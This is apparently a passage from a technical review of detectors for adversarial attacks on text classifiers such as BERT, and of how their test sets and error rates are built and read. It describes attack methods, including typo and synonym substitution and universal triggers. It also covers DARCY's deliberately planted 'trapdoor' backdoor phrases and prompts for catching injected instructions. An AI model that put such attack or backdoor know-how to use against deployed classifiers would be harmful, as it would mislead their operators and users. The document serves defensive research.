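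| Translation into another language and back | 90.9% | 95.1% | 61.5% | 68.1% |

The typo attack could make up to 256 edits to an IMDB review, so some of its texts were badly mangled. The translation results are more interesting, because a paraphrase contains few of the suspicious words that some detectors look for. But the clean texts in this test had not been translated, so the detectors may have learned to recognise machine translation rather than attacks. If so, they would also flag a genuine review that someone had translated.

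The extra language models in MDRE often added little to its accuracy. On word replacement in IMDB, MDRE was 75.4% accurate with BERT alone and 75.6% with all four models.

*Geometry-Guided Adversarial Prompt Detection via Curvature and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) reports that averaging the local intrinsic dimension (LID) of individual words does not separate adversarial prompts from ordinary ones. It measures the LID of the whole prompt instead.

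### DISP: judging one token at a time

In *Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained a detector that labels each token as altered or unaltered. Their system, DISP, uses BERT to turn each token into a vector Tᵢ that reflects its context. It then computes a score w_c · Tᵢ + b_c for each label c, where w_c and b_c are learned weights, and picks the label with the higher score.

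DISP's developers trained it on texts they had altered with random typos, random words and words with similar vectors. In "Old-form moviemaking at its best", for example, "best" might become "bets", "aggrandize" or "way". DISP does the same job as the ELECTRA discriminator in RTD-Guard, but it learned from simulated attacks rather than from a language model's ordinary training.

The table shows the F1 score for finding altered tokens.

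| Change | SST-2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted letter | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Random word | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| Word with a similar vector | 0.51 | 0.20 |

Attackers mostly use words that resemble the original, which are the hardest for DISP to find. Scores are lower on IMDB partly because altered tokens make up a much smaller share of a long review, so false alarms count for more. A spelling checker found 94% of the words with inserted letters in IMDB, but it also flagged about 22 unaltered words for each altered word it found.

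DISP also repairs the text. A second network masks each flagged token and predicts a word vector for the gap from two tokens on either side. DISP then inserts the word whose vector is closest. It replaced a misspelt "original" with "imaginative", which preserved the sentiment. In "My reaction in a word: disapponitment", it had almost no context and inserted "that", which lost the sentiment.

A detector that flags tokens needs a separate rule for flagging whole texts. Liu and colleagues counted DISP as correct on an adversarial text if the repair restored the original label, and on a clean text if the repair left the label unchanged. By this measure, it was correct on 89.4% of IMDB texts for typos and 77.1% for word replacement. An operator doesn't know the original label but could flag any text whose label changes after repair. This rule gives the same results when there are two labels, but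 when there are three, as in entailment, a repair could replace one wrong label with another. Liu and colleagues would count that as a failure, even though the operator would have flagged the text.

### DARCY: planting traps for universal triggers

Le, Park and Lee (2020) designed the detector DARCY to catch universal triggers. In *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY*, they deliberately give the victim model a weakness so that an attacker will find it.

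1. DARCY chooses a "trapdoor" for each label, such as "queen gambit" for the positive label.
2. It adds the trapdoor to negative training texts, labels them positive, and trains the victim on both these and the ordinary texts. The training minimises L_clean + γ·L_trap, where the weight γ controls how strongly the model learns the trapdoor.
3. It trains a small network to tell texts with a trapdoor from ordinary ones, using the output of the victim's last layer.

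The victim model now associates "queen gambit" with positive reviews. An attacker searching for a trigger that makes negative reviews look positive should therefore find this phrase or something with a similar effect. The second network can recognise triggers that are similar in effect but worded differently, which checking for the exact phrase would miss.

DARCY picks trapdoor words that move texts far from the other classes, keeping trapdoors for the same label close together and those for different labels apart. "Awful" would be a poor trapdoor for the positive label because the victim model would have difficulty learning the association. DARCY can plant several trapdoors for each label in case an attacker avoids one.

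Against attackers who did not know about the trapdoors, the AUROC was 0.99 in most tests and the average FPR was below 1%. The victim's performance on clean text did not drop. Le and colleagues also tried a simpler method, in which the operator runs the trigger search on the model and trains a detector on the triggers it finds. This worked about as well on most datasets, but its AUROC on SST-2 was only about 0.75. They suggest that SST-2 has many more possible triggers, so the operator's searches may miss the ones an attacker would use.

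DARCY requires retraining the victim, so it does not suit someone who rents a classifier from another company. A trapdoor also works as a trigger, so anyone who learns the phrase can change the victim's answer unless the second network detects the attack.

### Asking a language model

The operator can also ask a large language model whether someone has tampered with a text. Sultana and colleagues wrote a prompt that explained the task, told the model to look for "subtle, intentional modifications", and asked for a yes or no answer. The prompt gave no examples of attacks.

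The models, which date from 2024, missed at least 92% of the texts from the two Deceptor pipelines. They also flagged up to 32% of clean texts. In 19 of the 20 tests, they flagged a larger share of the clean texts than of the altered ones. The clean texts were spam, abuse and false claims, which already look suspicious, and the attacks had made the altered versions milder.

Another test suggests the same confusion between harmful content and tampering. Sultana and colleagues tried an existing prompt for detecting prompt injections, which asks whether a text would be safe to send to a chatbot. With this prompt, the model flagged 92% of clean spam messages but no clean sentences from SST-2. When they asked directly about injected prompts, the model caught every injection with no false alarms. Language models can evidently recognise tampering that leaves an explicit instruction in the text.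 Current models might do better on subtle changes.

### Clean data or examples of attacks

These detectors differ most in what the operator must have before using them.

| Detector | Adversarial texts for training | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, token loss | None | A language model |
| RDE, LAROUSSE | None | The victim's training texts and internal vectors |
| LID | Examples of the attack | Training texts, vectors from every layer |
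| MDRE | Examples of the attack | Training texts, vectors from four models |
| DISP | Simulated typos and word replacements | A corpus of ordinary text |
| DARCY | Texts with planted trapdoors | Retraining the victim |
| Prompting | None | A large language model |

RDE and LAROUSSE need only clean training data, so their operator does not have to guess which attack will come next. But they flag unusual texts in general. Reviews of a new kind of product, or in a dialect that the training data lacks, may also produce unusual vectors. The entailment results of Liu and colleagues may reflect this problem. Their clean MultiNLI test texts came from different sources than the training texts, and they suggest that this is one reason why detection was much less accurate than on IMDB.

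A trained detector can learn to ignore harmless oddities and recognize the signs of a particular attack, but it needs examples, and the operator may have none from real attackers. DISP and DARCY generate their own, which works to the extent that real attacks resemble them. DISP's simulated typos probably resemble real ones closely, but its random word swaps are cruder than the substitutions that TextFooler or BAE would make.

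## How test sets for detectors are built

Researchers test a detector on a mixture of adversarial and clean texts, and how they assemble it can change the score. Yoo and colleagues tested the detector RDE on IMDB reviews with the same attack (TF-adjusted) and victim model (BERT), and report an F1 of 95.0% with one way of sampling the texts and 73.7% with another.

### Two ways of sampling

Both procedures start from the benchmark's own test set:

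- In disjoint sampling, which Yoo and colleagues call Scenario 1, researchers draw two sets of texts that do not overlap. They attack the texts in one set that the victim classifies correctly, and keep the successful results as the adversarial texts. The other set supplies the clean texts.
- In shared sampling, or Scenario 2, they draw only one set. They attack it in the same way, but the whole set also serves as the clean texts. Every adversarial text therefore has a clean twin, the original that the attack altered.

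Mozes and colleagues used shared sampling to test FGWS, as did Le and colleagues for DARCY.

Suppose researchers have 1,000 source texts and a victim model with 92% accuracy, about the same as BERT's on IMDB. Yoo and colleagues report that TextFooler succeeded on 99% of the IMDB reviews it attempted against BERT, BAE on 64% and TF-adjusted on 11%. With shared sampling, the researchers attack the 920 texts the victim classifies correctly. At its 11% success rate, TF-adjusted flips the victim's prediction on 101 of them, so the test set has 101 adversarial texts and 1,000 clean ones. With disjoint sampling, the researchers can get equal numbers of each by setting aside 908 texts to attack and keeping the other 92 as clean texts. The victim classifies 835 of the 908 correctly, and TF-adjusted flips its prediction on 92 of those.

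The table shows the results for all three attacks, with the F1 of a hypothetical detector that always has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%.

| Attack | Shared: adversarial / clean | Shared: F1 | Disjoint: adversarial / clean | Disjoint: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 911 / 1,000 | 89.6% | 476 / 477 | 90.0% |
| BAE | 589 / 1,000 | 87.0% | 370 / 371 | 90.0% |
| TF-adjusted | 101 / 1,000 | 62.3% | 92 / 92 | 90.0% |

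The detector is equally good against all three attacks, but shared sampling gives it a much lower F1 against the one that seldom succeeds. F1 depends on precision, and with ten clean texts for every adversarial one, even a modest FPR produces as many false alarms as correct detections. The ratio of clean to adversarial texts does not affect TPR or AUROC.

On IMDB, RDE's TPR against TF-adjusted was 98.8% with both kinds of sampling, and its AUROC was 0.987 with one and 0.986 with the other. Judged by F1, however, TF-adjusted was the easiest of four attacks for RDE to detect with disjoint sampling and the hardest with shared sampling. On AG News, where TF-adjusted succeeded on only 5% of texts, RDE's F1 fell from 95.4% with disjoint sampling to 47.4% with shared sampling, although its TPR fell by less than two percentage points.

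The drawback of disjoint sampling is that it uses up source texts. With 92 adversarial texts, a measured TPR of 90% has a margin of error of about six percentage points. Colombo and colleagues, who use disjoint sampling in STAKEOUT, found that the selection of clean texts could also move the FPR on IMDB by more than 30 points.

### Clean texts that differ from the attacked ones

In both procedures, every adversarial text started as one that the victim model got right, but the clean texts include some that it gets wrong, 80 out of 1,000 in the example. A detector that looks for signs of victim error may flag many of these 80 texts. If researchers set the FPR at 10%, which allows 100 false alarms, these texts could account for most of them.

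The few texts on which TF-adjusted succeeds were probably borderline already, so a detector might have flagged them even before the attack. Shared sampling includes their unaltered originals, but they make up only 101 of the 1,000 clean texts.

Researchers could deal with both problems by comparing the 101 adversarial texts only with their 101 twins. The two groups would have the same subjects, nearly the same lengths and the same original difficulty, so any difference in the scores would come from the alteration. But the twins are not typical of the texts a classifier receives, so researchers would still need a random sample of clean texts to estimate how many false alarms an operator should expect.

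### Failed attacks

Both procedures discard the altered texts that did not fool the victim. Asthana and colleagues also keep only successful attacks, as do Tuck and Verma. In the example, TF-adjusted fails on 819 of its 920 attempts. An attacker who cannot query the victim would not know which attempts had failed and might post them all. The failed attempts cause no wrong labels, but an operator who wants to discard every altered text would need to catch them too.

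Yoo and colleagues give preliminary results in an appendix with failed attack attempts counted as adversarial. The AUROC of RDE and of the plain Gaussian detector hardly changed for TextFooler and PWWS, which rarely fail, but dropped sharply for BAE and TF-adjusted. RDE still did considerably better than the plain Gaussian detector in most cases.

A drop like this can occur even if the detector catches successful attacks just as well. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.99 on successful attacks and 0.5, the chance level, on failed attempts. With the numbers in the example, its overall AUROC would be 0.985 for TextFooler, 0.81 for BAE and 0.55 for TF-adjusted. Yoo and colleagues warn that some failed attempts are almost identical to clean text, so a low detection rate in this test does not show that an attack is especially subtle.

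Failed attempts also differ in how much they change the text. An attack with strict constraints may find no acceptable replacement and leave the text unchanged, so there is nothing to detect. TextFooler may replace every word it can and still fail, leaving a badly garbled text that a detector should catch. Researchers could remove the unchanged texts and report the TPR on the other failures separately.

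### Attacks that stop as soon as the label flips

Even successful attacks may be easy to detect, since they leave many texts close to the victim model's decision boundary. Yin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ADDMU*, found that the detector RDE mostly caught adversarial texts for which the victim's top two labels had similar probabilities, and often missed those the victim misclassified with high confidence.

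Some test sets consist of "far-boundary" texts, for which the attack keeps searching after the label flips, until the victim model's confidence in the wrong label reaches a minimum. The minimum was 0.9 on SST-2, Yelp and AG News and 0.7 on SNLI, which made the victim about as confident on adversarial texts as on clean ones. The longer search did little further damage to the meaning. On SST-2, people rated how well the changes preserved it at 3.96 out of 5 for the ordinary attacks and 3.90 for the far-boundary versions.

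RDE's AUROC on the far-boundary texts was 0.815 for TextFooler on SST-2 and 0.827 on Yelp, compared with the 0.877 and 0.964 that Yoo and colleagues report for ordinary TextFooler attacks on BERT. RDE was much weaker on the far-boundary texts but still well above chance. Yin and colleagues fixed the FPR at 10%, where a detector that flagged a random tenth of all texts would have an F1 of about 17%, and RDE's F1 ranged from 30.8% to 47.9%. They describe RDE as worse than random guessing because its F1 was below 50%, but 50% is the wrong baseline at that FPR.

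The detector ADDMU measures how much the victim model's output varies when parts of the network are switched off at random, and how much confidence the model loses when random words are masked. In most of the tests in the paper that introduced it, ADDMU kept more than 90% of its performance on far-boundary texts. An attacker can make such texts without knowing which detector is in use, so they belong in an ordinary test set.

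### How TCAB was assembled

TCAB is far larger than the other test sets. Asthana and colleagues spent a year generating it. They trained BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet on each of six datasets, three for sentiment and three for abuse, and attacked the test texts that each model classified correctly. This produced 1,504,607 successful attacks, and they added 909,987 clean texts.

The choice of attacks depended partly on which software worked. Xie, Brophy and colleagues (2022) describe an earlier version of the dataset in *Identifying Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*. They tried the 16 attacks in TextAttack and the 13 in a similar library, OpenAttack. Only eight from TextAttack and four from OpenAttack consistently fooled the victim models without crashing, and TCAB uses these twelve.

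The limit of 500 queries per text also affected which adversarial texts TCAB contains. TextFooler succeeded on 51% of IMDB reviews in TCAB, compared with 99% in the benchmark by Yoo and colleagues, where it made an average of 558 queries per review. The victim models differed, but the limit probably explains much of the gap. Several attacks, including TextFooler, failed on texts of more than 1,000 words. A detector could therefore learn to label very long texts as clean based on their length rather than on whether they show signs of an attack.

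The attacks are also unevenly represented. On SST-2, TCAB has about 74,100 successful texts from DeepWordBug but only 5,500 from TextFooler, even though TextFooler had the higher success rate (94% versus 79%). These figures imply roughly 94,000 attempts with DeepWordBug and 6,000 with TextFooler. A detector's overall TPR on SST-2 would therefore depend much more on DeepWordBug's typos than on TextFooler's synonyms.

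### Detecting and naming the attacks in TCAB

Asthana and colleagues trained detectors to decide whether an attack had altered a text and to name the attack. The simpler detector was a BERT model that used only the text. The fuller one added three groups of features and passed everything to a set of decision trees. The added features were surface properties of the text, such as its length and punctuation; each word's probability under language models; and the attacked model's outputs, internal activations and gradients.

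The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class, for attacks on RoBERTa. Guessing would give 50% for detection and 8.3% for naming the attack, where the possible answers are eleven attacks and "clean".

| Dataset | Detection, text only | Detection, all features | Naming, text only | Naming, all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate tweets | 91.1% | 91.8% | 77.5% | 80.4% |
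| IMDB | 93.9% | 97.3% | 69.3% | 78.9% |
| SST-2 | 92.8% | 92.0% | 59.0% | 65.8% |
| Wikipedia | 88.2% | 92.8% | 46.2% | 56.7% |
| Hatebase | 90.2% | 93.3% | 58.2% | 64.0% |
| Civil Comments | 87.1% | 90.5% | 60.0% | 64.2% |

Across all datasets and victim models, the averages were 91.7% for detecting an attack and 66.7% for naming it. The extra features helped more with naming than with detection. Naming can be useful if, for example, many accounts post texts altered by the same attack, which could be a sign of a coordinated campaign. Xie and colleagues found that VIPER's look-alike characters were easy to identify, while their system often confused the genetic attack with HotFlip, both of which came from OpenAttack.

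On the abuse datasets, the detectors may have learned to recognise abuse as well as attacks. All the adversarial texts there began as toxic comments, but Asthana and colleagues describe the clean texts as a random sample of the test set, and only 9.6% of the Wikipedia comments are toxic. A detector that flagged every toxic comment could catch all the adversarial texts and wrongly flag only about 9.6% of the clean ones, for a balanced accuracy of 95%, which is higher than the 92.8% in the table. The same method would achieve only about 58% on Hatebase, where 83.2% of the texts are toxic, so the 93.3% there is better evidence that the detector recognises attacks. Using only toxic comments as the clean texts would remove the problem.

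The attack software may also leave marks in the text. In the paper's altered versions of one Wikipedia comment, both OpenAttack versions have an extra space before the first comma, while none of the four TextAttack versions do. A detector could learn to recognise OpenAttack's formatting instead of the changes that fooled the victim model. Researchers could check for this by passing clean texts through the same software without altering any words.

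### Keeping versions of a text together

TCAB contains up to 36 adversarial versions of one source text, from twelve attacks on three victim models. On Civil Comments, all twelve attacks often succeeded on the same comment. If researchers split these versions at random between training and test data, many test texts would have near-copies in the training data, a problem known as leakage.

If a comment has twelve adversarial versions and one clean copy, a detector that recognised the comment and always answered "altered" would be right 12 times out of 13 without learning anything about attacks. With 60% of the texts in the training data, as in TCAB, the chance that a given version in the test set has none of the other twelve in the training data is less than one in 50,000.

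Asthana and colleagues put all versions of a source text, including the clean one, in the same split so that near-copies don't appear in both the training and test data. They use 60% of the data for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. Keeping versions together matters for any trained detector tested with shared sampling, since each adversarial text then has at least one near-copy in the dataset.

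Grouping by source text may still miss some overlaps. Asthana and colleagues describe their version of SST-2 as 68,221 phrases from 11,855 sentences, so a phrase and a longer one that contains it could end up in different splits. Entailment datasets have a similar problem. SNLI, for example, usually pairs each premise with several hypotheses. Grouping by sentence in SST-2 and by premise in SNLI would be safer.

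### Different programs with the same name

Two papers may report results for the same attack but use different implementations of it. TCAB includes two versions of TextBugger. TextAttack's version needs only the victim model's outputs, changes characters and checks sentence similarity. OpenAttack's version needs full access to the victim model and changes both characters and words. On IMDB, TextAttack's version succeeded on 57% of reviews and OpenAttack's on 79%.

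The two versions also change text differently. In a Wikipedia comment that began "YOu moron", TextAttack's version changed only "moron", to "moon". OpenAttack's version kept "moron" but changed "study" to "studying", "fools" to "fols", "used like" to "utilized loves" and "are" to "zre". A detector that looks for several odd words would catch the second text much more easily. In the human study, raters gave the original label to 67% of the SST-2 texts from TextAttack's version but only 50% of those from OpenAttack's. The naming experiments treat the two versions as one attack, so the results do not show how well a detector can tell them apart.

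Tuck and Verma test GPS with the TextDefender library's modified version of BERT-Attack, which swaps whole words. The original can be very slow because it considers 48 options for each piece of a word, which gives a four-piece word about 5.3 million combinations. The modified version is practical to run, but it may produce different replacements for words that BERT splits into pieces, so Tuck and Verma's detection rates for BERT-Attack might not hold for the original.

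A library's version of an attack can use different settings from the paper that introduced the attack. Garg and Ramakrishnan set BAE's minimum sentence similarity at 0.8, but Yoo and colleagues list it as 0.94 for the TextAttack version. For TextFooler, Yoo and colleagues give 0.5 in the main text and 0.84 in the appendix. With a higher minimum, fewer attacks succeed and the changes are subtler, so a detection result is hard to interpret without knowing the library, its version and the thresholds.

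### Which tasks and victims the tests cover

The main test sets resemble one another closely:

| Test set | Tasks | Victims | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoo and colleagues | Sentiment, news topics | BERT, RoBERTa, two older networks | 4 |
| Colombo and colleagues | Sentiment, news topics | BERT, RoBERTa | 9 |
| Asthana and colleagues | Sentiment, abuse | BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet | 12 |
| Yin and colleagues | Sentiment, news topics, entailment | BERT, RoBERTa | 4 |
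| Tuck and Verma | Sentiment, news topics | RoBERTa, DeBERTa | 3 |

In nearly all of these tests, the victim model classifies a single English text. The exception is SNLI, where Yin and colleagues tested detectors on pairs of sentences. The perplexity detector's AUROC against TextFooler was 0.780 on SNLI, between its scores on SST-2 (0.724) and AG News (0.911), so entailment was not unusually hard for it. But Liu and colleagues found that their two detectors were much less accurate on MultiNLI than on IMDB.

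Detectors that hide words, such as WDR, have trouble with short reviews whose label depends on one word. Entailment may be even harder for them, because the correct answer often depends on a word such as "not" or "some". Results on long film reviews are a poor guide to how many false alarms these detectors would raise on entailment.

The victim models are also small. The two that Tuck and Verma use have 125 million and 184 million parameters, while Llama-3-70B, one of the victims in the tests by Sultana and colleagues, has about 70 billion. Sultana and colleagues did not test detectors such as RDE and GPS, which need the victim's internal vectors. An operator could get these vectors from Llama, whose parameters are public, but not from GPT-4o.

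An adversarial text that made BERT give the wrong answer may not fool Llama, and it would then count as a failed attack. To test detectors with a larger victim, researchers would therefore have to run each existing text through the new model and keep those that still change its label, or repeat the attacks from the beginning. Filtering the old texts would take less computation, but it would favour changes that fool many models, including changes that altered the text's correct label.

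## Error rates, thresholds and averages over several attacks

Two researchers can test the same detectors on the same test set and still disagree about which is best, because they report different error rates or average them differently. The STAKEOUT benchmark, which Colombo and colleagues published with their detector LAROUSSE, covers enough attacks and measures to show how this happens.

### The STAKEOUT benchmark

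STAKEOUT combines nine attacks, three datasets (SST-2, AG News and IMDB) and two victim models (BERT and RoBERTa). The models correctly label between 91.9% and 94.7% of the clean test texts. DeepWordBug, TextBugger and an attack by Pruthi and colleagues make typos. The other six attacks replace words: TextFooler, TF-adjusted, PWWS, BAE, an attack by Kuleshov and colleagues that uses neighbouring word vectors, and IGA, a genetic algorithm. Colombo and colleagues also tried CheckList's alterations and a few other attacks, but these either rarely fooled the models or crashed.

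The test sets were built by disjoint sampling, and each test was repeated with ten random seeds, which changed the selection of clean texts. Nine attacks, three datasets and ten seeds give 270 results for each detector and victim. The table shows the averages. The false positive rates (FPRs) are for a threshold low enough to catch 90% of the adversarial texts.

| Detector | AUROC, BERT | FPR, BERT | AUROC, RoBERTa | FPR, RoBERTa |
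|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.761 | 58.4% | 0.777 | 56.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance, last layer | 0.888 | 49.7% | 0.899 | 44.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance, logits | 0.901 | 32.3% | 0.900 | 31.9% |
| LAROUSSE, last layer | 0.920 | 32.1% | 0.934 | 29.0% |
| LAROUSSE, logits | 0.919 | 35.8% | 0.928 | 32.1% |

LAROUSSE, which measures how deep a text's vector lies among the training vectors, has the best averages. Its AUROC of 0.920 looks much better than its false positive rate (FPR), since it flags nearly a third of clean texts. Its AUROC is also clearly higher than that of the Mahalanobis distance on BERT's logits, but the two have almost the same FPR.

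The averages hide large differences between attacks. These are the results for LAROUSSE with BERT's last layer:

| Attack | AUROC | FPR at 90% TPR |
|---|---|---|
| TF-adjusted | 0.969 | 7.9% |
| TextFooler | 0.933 | 18.3% |
| BAE | 0.913 | 22.9% |
| PWWS | 0.913 | 28.6% |
| TextBugger | 0.946 | 32.7% |
| Kuleshov and colleagues | 0.919 | 47.0% |
| DeepWordBug | 0.916 | 48.8% |
| IGA | 0.901 | 60.9% |
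| Pruthi and colleagues | 0.858 | 68.9% |

TF-adjusted makes the subtlest changes, yet it is the easiest attack for LAROUSSE to detect, probably because the few texts it succeeded on were already borderline. The FPR averages 50.1% for the three typo attacks and 30.9% for the six that replace words, which suggests that typo attacks are harder to detect. Colombo and colleagues conclude the opposite, that attacks on words are harder to detect than attacks on characters.

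IGA's average probably makes it look harder to detect than it is. IGA failed on IMDB, so its average must come from AG News and SST-2 alone. IMDB is the easiest of the three datasets for LAROUSSE, with an average FPR of 14.5%, compared with 39.8% on AG News and 42.8% on SST-2.

The nine FPRs in the table have a mean of 37.3%, but the paper reports an overall average of 32.1%. Accounting for the missing IGA results on IMDB would lower the mean only to 36.4%, and the paper does not explain the rest of the gap. LAROUSSE's lead of 0.2 percentage points over the Mahalanobis distance on logits is much smaller than this discrepancy, so it is not evidence that LAROUSSE raises fewer false alarms.

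The choice of clean texts also affects the FPR. On IMDB, the FPR for the Pruthi and Kuleshov attacks varied by more than 30 points between seeds. A researcher who tested two detectors once each, on different samples of clean reviews, could easily find a large difference that doesn't exist. Testing both detectors on the same samples and comparing their results sample by sample would remove much of this noise.

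Colombo and colleagues report an average FPR of 32.1 ± 24.1. The 24.1 combines the differences between seeds with the much more systematic differences between attacks and datasets, so it is not a margin of error for the average.

### Why AUROC and FPR disagree

LAROUSSE has almost the same AUROC for BAE (0.913) and DeepWordBug (0.916), but its false positive rate (FPR) when catching 90% of adversarial texts is more than twice as high for DeepWordBug. Detectors can also rank differently on the two measures. On DeepWordBug, perplexity has a lower AUROC than LAROUSSE (0.855 against 0.916) but a better FPR (38.8% against 48.8%).

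This can happen because AUROC averages over every possible threshold, while the FPR describes just one. Consider two made-up detectors:

- Detector A scores 85% of the adversarial texts above every clean text, but it cannot tell the other 15% from clean texts.
- Detector B scores 85% of the clean texts below every adversarial text, but it cannot tell the other 15% from adversarial texts.

Both have an AUROC of 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.925, since each ranks 85% of the pairs correctly and guesses on the rest. Their error rates are very different:

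| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.925 | 0.925 |
| TPR at an FPR of 10% | 86.5% | 66.7% |
| FPR at a TPR of 90% | 33.3% | 13.5% |

Detector A easily catches 85% of the attacks but scores the other 15% like clean text. To catch 90%, it has to flag a third of that remainder, which means also flagging a third of the clean texts. LAROUSSE has similar averages for BERT, although its scores may be distributed differently.

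The example also suggests one reason why the FPR varies so much between samples. Each extra percentage point of TPR raises detector A's FPR by 6.7 points. With 500 adversarial texts, a measured TPR of 90% has a margin of error of about 2.6 points, which corresponds to more than 17 points of FPR in either direction.

### Fixing one error rate or the other

Yoo and colleagues set the FPR at 10% and report the TPR. Colombo and colleagues say that they follow this procedure, but they set the TPR at 90% and report the FPR. The two procedures measure different points on the ROC curve, so they can rank detectors differently. Of the two made-up detectors, A is better at an FPR of 10% and B is better at a TPR of 90%.

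A reader needs the whole ROC curve to convert a detection rate at a fixed FPR into an FPR at a fixed detection rate. For example, the detector RDE, which measures how far a text's vector lies from those of the training texts, catches 66.1% of TextFooler's attacks on SST-2 at an FPR of 10%. To catch 90%, it would have to flag more than 10% of clean texts, but the figure does not show whether it would flag 20% or 60%. Comparing RDE's 66.1% with LAROUSSE's FPR of 18.3% for TextFooler would therefore not show which detector is better, even if both figures came from the same dataset.

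Yoo and colleagues describe TPR in words that fit precision, but the figures they report are recall, which can add to the confusion.

Tuck and Verma report a third kind of figure, the accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of clean and adversarial texts. Their detector GPS is 88.7% accurate against TextFooler on AG News with RoBERTa as the victim. On a balanced test set, a detector's accuracy is the average of its TPR and the share of clean texts it doesn't flag, so this result shows only that the TPR is 77.4 percentage points higher than the FPR. GPS might catch 97.4% of attacks and flag 20% of clean texts, or catch 78.4% and flag 1%, and an operator would want to know which.

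STAKEOUT also includes a classification error, which Colombo and colleagues describe as the lowest that any fixed threshold gives. An operator could not count on achieving it, because finding the best threshold requires knowing which test texts are adversarial. The published figures also do not fit this description. If no threshold gives an error below e, the AUROC can be at most 1 − 2e². LAROUSSE's reported error of 36.7% for the attack by Pruthi and colleagues would limit its AUROC to 0.731, but the paper gives 0.858. For TextFooler, PWWS and BAE, the reported error is the average of the FPR and the 10% of adversarial texts that the detector misses. The reported error therefore seems to repeat much of the information in the FPR, and LAROUSSE's true lowest error is probably lower than the reported figure.

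### When few texts are adversarial

Most test sets contain about as many adversarial texts as clean ones, but a deployed classifier may receive far more clean texts. If 10 of 1,000 incoming texts are adversarial, a detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10% catches 9 of the 10 attacks but also flags 99 of the 990 clean texts. Only 9 of its 108 alarms are correct, a precision of 8.3%. On a balanced test set, the same detector would have a precision of 90%.

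In general, if π is the share of texts that are adversarial,

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR).

The table keeps the TPR at 90% and the number of attacks at 10 in 1,000, and varies the FPR. The first row uses LAROUSSE's average for BERT.

| FPR | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32.1% | 9 | 318 | 2.8% |
| 10% | 9 | 99 | 8.3% |
| 1% | 9 | 10 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 1 | 90% |

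The acceptable FPR depends on what happens to flagged texts. A moderator could perhaps read 108 comments to find 9 attacks. A company that automatically discards flagged reviews would lose 99 genuine ones to remove 9 altered ones, which could distort its results more than the attacks did. Yoo and colleagues say that the rate should depend on the application, and that researchers should adopt a rate below 10% as detectors improve.

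Accuracy is especially misleading when attacks are rare. The detector in the example makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 texts, so it is 90% accurate. A detector that never flags anything would be 99% accurate.

Testing at a very low FPR requires many clean texts. The SST-2 test set has about 1,800 sentences. Even if researchers used all of them as clean texts, an FPR of 0.1% would produce only about two false alarms, and a chance difference of one or two could double the measured rate or reduce it to zero.

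Research on detecting machine-written text has the same problem. *Non-Parametric Machine Text Detection via Multi-View Gaussian Processes* (2026) reports the area under only the part of the ROC curve where the FPR is at most 1%, because the full AUROC was too close to its maximum to show differences between detectors. This measure would also suit detectors of adversarial text, particularly on IMDB, where RDE's AUROC is above 0.95 for all four attacks in the benchmark by Yoo and colleagues.

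### One threshold for every attack

An operator has to choose a threshold before knowing which attack, if any, produced a text. To get an FPR of 10%, the operator can run the detector on a sample of clean texts and set the threshold at the score that only 10% of them exceed. This requires no adversarial texts, so the threshold is the same for every attack.

If the TPR is set at 90% instead, the threshold depends on the scores of the adversarial texts, so STAKEOUT uses a new threshold for each attack. LAROUSSE flags only 7.9% of clean texts at the threshold for TF-adjusted, but 68.9% at the much lower threshold for the attack by Pruthi and colleagues. An operator who wanted to catch at least 90% of every attack would have to use the lowest threshold, and would flag about 69% of clean texts even when all the attacks came from TF-adjusted. With the highest threshold, LAROUSSE would miss far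 more than 10% of the texts from Pruthi's attack.

The average FPR of 32.1% therefore applies only if the operator knows which attack produced each text and adjusts the threshold to suit it, in which case the operator would not need a detector. The figure can still help to compare how well detectors separate each attack from clean text, but it does not predict how many false alarms to expect. An average TPR at a fixed FPR does not have this flaw, because it is the share of attacked texts that a detector with a single threshold would catch if all the attacks were equally common.

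The same objection applies to any other setting that researchers tune for each attack. FGWS, which replaces rare words with common ones, needs a threshold for what counts as rare. Yoo and colleagues tuned this threshold separately on held-out examples of each attack they tested, which gave FGWS information that an operator would not have. Their own detector, RDE, used the same settings throughout. RDE's wins over FGWS are more convincing because FGWS had this advantage, which could also explain some of FGWS's wins over RDE.

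Even a threshold based only on clean texts may fail if the clean texts change. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), a study of nine detectors of machine-written text, set each threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of ordinary human writing. The detectors then flagged up to 100% of human writing that had been altered in the ways attackers alter machine-written text. Detectors of adversarial text, unlike these, are supposed to flag altered texts. But genuine reviews can also contain typos, unusual characters or the output of a translation program, and a detector whose threshold was set on tidy reviews may flag many of them.

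### How the average decides the winner

Researchers who test several attacks usually want a single figure for each detector. The table gives the TPRs that Yoo and colleagues report for FGWS and RDE on SST-2 at an FPR of 10%, with BERT as the victim model.

| Detector | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | Mean | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGWS | 60.8% | 79.9% | 34.7% | 58.5% | 34.7% |
| RDE | 66.1% | 54.3% | 48.0% | 56.1% | 48.0% |

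FGWS has the higher mean over the three attacks, but RDE does better on two of them and in the worst case. The higher mean comes entirely from FGWS's result on the other attack, PWWS, which takes synonyms from a thesaurus and often inserts rare words.

A plain mean weights the three attacks equally, but nobody has evidence that they are equally common. If TextFooler and BAE are equally common, FGWS catches more attacks than RDE only when PWWS accounts for more than about 27% of the total. If PWWS accounts for 20%, RDE would catch 56.5% of the attacks and FGWS 54.2%. A benchmark designer's choice of how many attacks of each type to include also affects which detector ranks first. Adding a second thesaurus-based attack would probably extend FGWS's lead, and adding a second attack like BAE would probably reverse it.

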